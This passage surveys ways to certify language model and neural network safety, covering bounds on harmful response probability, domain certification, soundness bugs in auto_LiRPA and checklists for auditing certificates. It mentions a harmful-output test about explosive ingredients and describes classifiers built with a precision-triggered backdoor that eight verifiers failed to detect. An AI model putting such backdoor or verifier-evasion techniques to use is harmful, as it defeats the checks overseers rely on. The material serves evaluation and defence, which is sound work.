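If 1,000 sampled responses are all harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a harmful response has an upper limit of 0.37%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3.7 million responses, all harmless. Unlike BEAVER's bounds, these intervals can miss the true value. Up to one in twenty may do so, and we can't tell which from the sample.

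For rare harms, the lower limit is usually zero, which leaves open whether the model can produce the harm at all. Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a tree search that gives a positive lower bound with certainty. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model. At each layer, they subtract the average residual stream of the harmless responses from that of the harmful ones to get a direction associated with harm. The search favours probable texts whose residual streams point in this direction. When the judge flags a text, the search adds its probability to the lower bound and stops exploring that branch, on the assumption that a harmful text stays harmful however it continues.

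This search reads the network's activations, but its soundness doesn't depend on them. Different harmful branches cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most p even if the direction is meaningless, and a bad direction only wastes runs. The second phase of the printed pseudocode is flawed because it leaves a harmful text among the candidates after counting it. A search that followed the pseudocode literally could count the same text twice, and the bound could then exceed p.

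One test asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and the judge looked for the names of three acids. At temperature 1, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found no bad responses and gave an interval of [0, 0.052] for p, the probability of a bad response. The tree search proved that p is at least about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the upper limit is more than 100,000 times the lower bound. In a similar test on Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper limit was 0.264. That upper limit corresponds to only 12 sampled responses, so the small budget makes sampling look worse than it is.

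Suresh and colleagues ran their own implementation of the tree search on 50 prompts per task, with the same number of expansions as BEAVER. On toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, the tree search certified 20 prompts as risky and BEAVER certified 47. But a prompt counts as risky in this test if at least a tenth of the probability is on bad responses, and the tree search is designed for much rarer harms. The tree search also gives no upper bound on harm, so it can never certify a prompt as safe.

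Another option is to estimate a rare probability without bounding it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a version of the model steered toward harmful output, then reweights each response by its probability under the original model. This takes far fewer samples than ordinary sampling when harm is rare, but the estimate can fall above or below the true probability.

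### From one prompt to a set of prompts

BEAVER's 300 prompts per task are drawn at random from a larger set of 4,096 to 10,000. The Clopper-Pearson interval can therefore use the number of risky prompts in the sample to bound the share of risky prompts in the full set. For Llama-3.3-70B on secure code, 155 of the 300 prompts were risky, so with 95% confidence at least 45.9% of the full set is risky. On privacy, this lower bound is at least 42% for every model.

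The combination gives only a lower bound on the share of risky prompts, because it counts open prompts as not risky. An upper bound would have to count them as risky, and for Llama on secure code that bound would be 275 of the 300 prompts.

### A guarantee for every prompt

An attacker is free to use a prompt that nobody has tested. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, cover all prompts by changing the system. Their method, VALID, suits products with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for health questions. It adds a small guide model G, which has learned only from on-topic text and never sees the prompt. The main model L proposes a response y of N tokens to the prompt x, and the system returns it only if

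log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN,

where k is a chosen threshold. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer. If M(y|x) is the probability that the whole system returns y, then for every prompt x

M(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y).

Only responses that pass the test are output, and any response y that passes has L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺG(y). Each attempt therefore produces y with probability at most 2ᵏᴺG(y), and T attempts produce it with probability at most T · 2ᵏᴺG(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so no choice of prompt can raise it.

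For a 20-token response with k = 5 and T = 1, the bound is (32 × 0.001)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, if the response is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.001. If the response is on-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.2, the bound is far above 1, so it doesn't limit the response's probability.

The theorem bounds the probability of each off-topic response separately. A company wants to know the probability of getting any off-topic response, which is the sum of these probabilities. Emde and colleagues call this sum intractable. For 20-token responses in the example, the sum is at most 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the guide writes an off-topic response of that length. For this bound to be below 1, the guide would have to write one less than about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which is too rare to check by sampling.

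They instead take the largest bound over a finite list of off-topic responses and call it a domain certificate. For a service with 10 requests per second, they suggest a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ to limit responses from the list to about one per year. But this certificate only limits each individual response to that rate. If the list had 10,000 entries, their total probability could reach 10⁻⁵, or about 3,000 such responses per year.

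The guarantee also makes the system reject some useful answers. In the medical test, L was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, G had 184 million parameters, and general-knowledge questions and answers served as off-topic text. With a certificate of 10⁻⁵, the system rejected 15% of on-topic responses. The next table gives scores on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. A question adds to the score only if L chooses the right option and the system would accept a correct written answer.

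| Domain certificate | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Raising the number of attempts, T, lets more on-topic answers through, and the bound grows only in proportion to T. A more serious limitation is that the guide scores the response without the question. "Once a year" is a good answer to how often to file a tax return, but it would also pass as an answer to how often to shower. The guide also captures little of a statement's meaning and may give opposite statements similar probabilities, so although VALID can keep a medical chatbot from giving tax advice, it can't ensure that the medical advice is correct.

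### What each guarantee covers

The methods differ in which prompts they cover, what they bound and how certain the result is.

| Method | Prompts | What it bounds | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | One | Total probability of acceptable responses, from both sides | Certain |
| BEAVER on sampled prompts | A distribution | Share of risky prompts, from below | Chosen confidence |
| Clopper-Pearson on responses | One | Total probability of harm, from both sides | Chosen confidence |
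| Tree search of Nazeri and colleagues | One | Total probability of harm, from below | Certain |
| VALID | All | Each off-topic response, from above | Certain |

The judge's mistakes carry over into the bounds from BEAVER and both methods of Nazeri and colleagues. In one of their tests, the judge counted a response as harmful because it named Scapy, a general Python tool for network data, even though it also warned that breaking into networks is illegal. In an earlier BEAVER experiment, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts counted as risky for one Llama model from 243 to 201 out of 318. All these bounds can be correct, but each uses a different definition of toxic. VALID needs no judge while it runs, but it relies on the guide's probabilities, and someone still has to decide which responses belong on the off-topic list.

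*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the judge's own error rate when the judge is a language model. The guarantee holds for one combination of generating model, decoding settings, system prompt and prompt distribution. That distribution may include attacks, but the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes.

A certificate for one prompt guarantees nothing about any other prompt, even one that differs by a single word. A certificate for a distribution of prompts covers new prompts from that distribution, but only as a group. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) lists changes that can invalidate its own sampling-based guarantee, including a different mix of attacks, different users and a new judge model. The guarantee also excludes attackers who adapt to the system. VALID's bound holds against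 such attackers, but only for one response at a time.

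## Checking that a certificate is sound and informative

Most people who receive a certificate get a program's verdict rather than a proof they can read line by line. Even if the theorem behind the program is correct, the code may contain a bug, or the network it analyzes may differ slightly from the one in use. A correct certificate may also prove very little.

### Two gaps in auto_LiRPA

auto_LiRPA is an open-source library that computes linear bounds for many kinds of networks, including transformers. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on it and won the field's annual competition in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar described two soundness gaps in version 0.7.0 of the library. They discovered both after a lower bound on a margin turned out to be higher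 than the margin at an input they had sampled from the set.

One soundness gap is in auto_LiRPA's upper bound for x². Over an interval, the chord is a valid upper bound, but a tangent is only a lower bound. On [0.5, 1.5] the chord is 2x − 0.75, which reaches the true maximum of 2.25 at x = 1.5. auto_LiRPA starts with this chord, but if the interval does not contain zero, a default setting meant to make the bounds smoother replaces it with the tangent at the midpoint, 2x − 1, which reaches only 2.0. On 60 random boxes with half-widths from 10⁻⁶ to 1, the bound was unsound on 36, with errors of up to 1.0.

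RMSNorm squares every coordinate, so the faulty bound affects it directly. If all coordinates lie in [0.5, 1.5], the root of their mean square can reach 1.5, but the faulty bound gives a maximum of √2, or about 1.41. The verifier would then compute that normalisation multiplies each coordinate by at least 0.71, when the factor can be as low as 0.67.

The library has a correct rule for squares but applies it only when it detects that the exponent is a constant, which it fails to do for the common PyTorch expression torch.pow(x, 2). Xie and Alanwar work around this by writing the square as x · x, which triggers the correct rule. LayerNorm code that computes its variance with torch.pow would need the same change. The error is at most r² for a coordinate whose interval has half-width r, so false certificates are most likely where the margin bound is barely positive or earlier layers have widened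 the intervals.

The other gap affects exp, sigmoid and tanh. The slope of a chord is the rise of the function divided by the width of the interval, but the library never divides by less than 10⁻⁸, so the slope is too small on narrower intervals. On [0, 10⁻⁹], for example, the chord of exp should have a slope of about 1, but the library uses 0.1, and the upper line ends 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ below the function.

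Such a small error matters when the perturbation is just as small. In the Mamba model where the problem appeared, 38,071 of 45,696 exponentials had input intervals narrower than 10⁻⁸ at a radius of 10⁻⁸. The margin bound was too high by about 62% of how much the perturbation could change the margin. Xie and Alanwar fixed this by widening each narrow interval to 10⁻⁸ before computing the lines, and 176 further checks found no violation. Softmax also uses exponentials, but at radii near 0.001 its score intervals should usually be much wider than 10⁻⁸.

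Gaps like these make a verifier certify more than it has proved. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used auto_LiRPA for the CROWN results in their comparisons, so any such error would inflate those results and understate the advantage of their method.

### Planted counterexamples

Verifier bugs are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every task in a set of vision transformer problems (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*). No other entrant found a counterexample for any of the tasks, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

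Zhou and colleagues therefore train networks with known mistakes. For a chosen input, one part of the training pushes a wrong class ahead of the right one by a small margin, because a large error would be easier for an attack to find. The other part trains the network to resist attacks everywhere else in the input set. They then discard every planted mistake that a stronger attack can find, which leaves 26 networks, some of them vision transformers, with 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier has a bug if it reports that it has verified any of these cases. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT.

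*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included a version in which every property is false. That version used simple feed-forward networks, so a verifier could pass without a correct rule for attention. In 2026 the competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one.

### Real numbers and deployed numbers

Most certificates apply to a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed model uses floating-point numbers and rounds after each step. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) points out that rounding in either the verifier or the network can invalidate a guarantee.

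In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes image classifiers with a hidden neuron that computes such a sum and changes the network's behaviour depending on the result. One of them classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another changed its output with the order of additions, which can depend on how many images are processed together. On the same graphics processor, it scored 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten. Eight verifiers, run in ten configurations, all failed to detect the first classifier's precision-triggered backdoor.

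An attacker built these networks on purpose, and the outputs of ordinary models differ much less between machines. But even small differences can matter when the certified margin is small. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If two logits in that range have a certified margin of 0.01, rounding can make them equal.

Outward rounding deals with errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. Computers normally round to the nearest available number, so a computed upper bound can end up slightly below the true one. With outward rounding, the verifier moves each lower bound down and each upper bound up after every operation. For a sum of n products xᵢyᵢ, Xie and Alanwar widen the result by

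(nu / (1 − nu)) Σᵢ |xᵢyᵢ|,

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. This covers every order of addition. They rechecked 208,020 certificates for state-space models in this way, and all of them survived. The margin bounds moved by at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ times 1 + |b|, where b is the bound.

Rounding therefore made almost no difference for those models, but it matters for the LSTMs and GRUs that Xie and Alanwar studied. There, interval arithmetic amplifies rounding errors so much from token to token that outward rounding would eliminate every certificate. The method also assumes that library functions such as exp are accurate to within a known error. They measured this error on ten million random inputs per function but did not prove a bound on it.

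Even a carefully rounded certificate applies only to the network in real-number arithmetic. In one Mamba model, 11% of the first layer's forgetting factors rounded to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the deployed model's state did not decay at those points as it would in the certified model. To cover the deployed model, a verifier would have to treat its rounding as a further perturbation. The formula above could do this for sums, but u is about 500 million times larger in 32-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit, and the extra width in the bounds would grow through the layers like any other uncertainty.

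If the deployed system always adds in the same known order, interval arithmetic that follows this order and the system's rounding rules covers the system's output. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves this for sums. Models that use integer or fixed-point arithmetic also avoid most of the problem.

### Tests for unsound bounds

The quickest test checks one operation at a time by drawing random intervals, computing the bounds, and comparing them with the function's values on a fine grid. It would have exposed the gap for squares in seconds.

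Bounds on the whole network can be tested by sampling inputs from the set and checking whether any outputs fall outside the bounds. Xie and Alanwar used random points, random corners of the box, and the corner that lowers the margin fastest according to the gradient. A gradient attack that searches for the smallest margin is a stronger test. Checking values inside the network against their bounds also helps, because loose bounds in later layers can hide an earlier error. An input disproves the bounds only if it lies exactly inside the set, so the 2026 competition stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs of counterexamples. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the competition accepts the counterexample but does not use it to overrule another tool's proof.

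Exhaustive search gives the exact answer on tiny problems. Rezazadeh and Davoodi compared their softmax algorithm with every corner of the score box for up to 16 tokens, or 65,536 corners. For word substitutions, one can run the model on every variant of a short sentence. The two-ReLU network from the first section is another test. Its exact range is [0, 2], so any upper bound below 2 is wrong.

When the radius is set to zero, the bounds should equal the ordinary output. auto_LiRPA's forward mode failed this test on GRUs. When the tested token was 64 positions before the end, the lower bound on the margin was typically about 1,770 below the true value, which is sound but too loose to be useful. Across all the recurrent models in the test, 23 lower bounds were above the true margin and therefore unsound. The likely cause is that the program calculates the lower and upper lines with different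 formulas, whose rounding errors then grow from token to token. The mixed pass for transformers also uses forward linear bounds, so it should be tested the same way.

None of these tests replaces the others. The last test would have missed both gaps described earlier, because they disappear at radius zero. Random sampling can miss a counterexample that occupies a tiny part of the set.

### Tests for vacuous bounds

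One ratio can reveal both unsound and loose bounds at small radii. Let D be the sum of the absolute derivatives of the margin with respect to all perturbed coordinates. If each coordinate can change by a very small ε, the margin can fall by about εD. Xie and Alanwar compare this with the fall in the verifier's lower bound b(ε):

R = (b(0) − b(ε)) / (εD).

The ideal value of R is 1. A value clearly below 1 means the bound is unsound, provided ε is small enough for the derivative to be accurate. For example, with a margin of 2, D = 50 and ε = 0.001, the true minimum is about 1.95. A bound of 1.96 gives R = 0.8 and must be unsound. A bound of 1.0 gives R = 20 and is sound but loose.

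A good ratio at a tiny radius doesn't guarantee a large certified radius. On three types of state-space models, a method that combines interval bounds with one backward pass was much tighter than plain intervals at ε = 10⁻⁶, but its certified radii were only 0.58 to 0.84 times those of plain intervals. The test is therefore worth repeating at the radius that matters. If the bound hardly changes when the radius doubles, as under the LayerNorm cap, it proves little about the particular input.

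### What a certified rate counts

A certification rate of 80% can mean 80% of all test examples or 80% of those the model classifies correctly. If the model is right on half the examples, the second is only 40% of all examples. Rezazadeh and Davoodi use both conventions in the same paper, the first for full blocks and the second for their simpler image tests.

A model can also be easy to certify because it ignores its input. Xie and Alanwar trained one type of state-space model three times and tested the resulting models on film reviews with synonym substitutions.

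| Training run | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 44.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 38.5% |

The second run has the highest certified accuracy, but its model gives nearly the same answer to every review. A report should therefore give ordinary accuracy alongside certified accuracy.

It also matters whether the researchers changed the model to make it easier to verify. Dropping the division from normalisation, as some earlier experiments did, creates a different model that needs its own accuracy test. Rewriting how the model computes the same function is harmless if the outputs still match. Xie and Alanwar had to rewrite their models for auto_LiRPA, and the rewritten models' margins matched those of the originals to within about 2 parts in 100 trillion.

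Radii are comparable only if the number of changed tokens and the distance measure are the same. Zhang, Huang and colleagues let every coordinate of every token vary by 0.001 to 0.002, whereas Shi and colleagues changed only one or two words and measured the change in l2 distance. With eight tokens of 128 coordinates each, a change of 0.002 in every coordinate has an l2 length of 0.064.

The share of examples that survive the best attack is an upper limit on the share that can be soundly certified. As in the earlier GPT-2 results, a certified share above this limit points to false certificates, but only if both figures cover the same examples. One of Xie and Alanwar's Mamba set-ups had 76.1% certified accuracy and 74.0% accuracy under attack. These figures don't contradict each other, because the attack covered only the first 100 of the 1,000 documents used for certification.

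### A short checklist

1. Write down the exact model, input set and property, including how many tokens can change.
2. Ask whether every step has a proof. A remainder estimated from samples, as in the GPT-2 certificates for deeper layers, does not.
3. Check the verifier's version and known bugs, and test each nonlinear operation separately.
4. Attack the model inside the certified set, compare with exhaustive search on a tiny model, and try radius zero. Reject the certificate if any valid input escapes.
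5. Compare the margin bound with the rounding error of the deployed arithmetic.
6. Find out which examples the rate leaves out, and read it next to the ordinary accuracy and the best attack.

### Reading one table

This table adds the average margin bounds to Rezazadeh and Davoodi's earlier rates for telling handwritten zeros from ones with 16 tokens per image.

| Radius | CROWN, certified | Vertex-CROWN, certified | CROWN, margin bound | Vertex-CROWN, margin bound |
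|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% | 1.915 | 4.552 |
| 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% | −8.263 | 2.426 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% | −74.505 | −2.142 |

The rates exclude misclassified images, so they can't be converted into shares of all images without the ordinary accuracy. Every pixel can change, which makes all 16 tokens uncertain at once. The model has a single attention layer, so the rates don't carry over to a deep network.

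At radius 0.05, the margin bounds are more informative than the rates. Both methods give lower bounds on the same margins, so the true average minimum is at least −2.142. CROWN's average bound is more than 72 lower, and all of that difference comes from loose bounds rather than fragile predictions.

At radius 0.03, Vertex-CROWN fails to certify 22.2% of the images. The table has no attack results, so we can't tell how many of these images have a real counterexample. Running an attack on them would narrow this down. The calculations used ordinary floating-point arithmetic without outward rounding, so the certificates most in doubt are those with margin bounds barely above zero. The averages don't show how many of these there are.

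To accept the certificate for a particular image, one would still need that image's own margin bound and the tests above.
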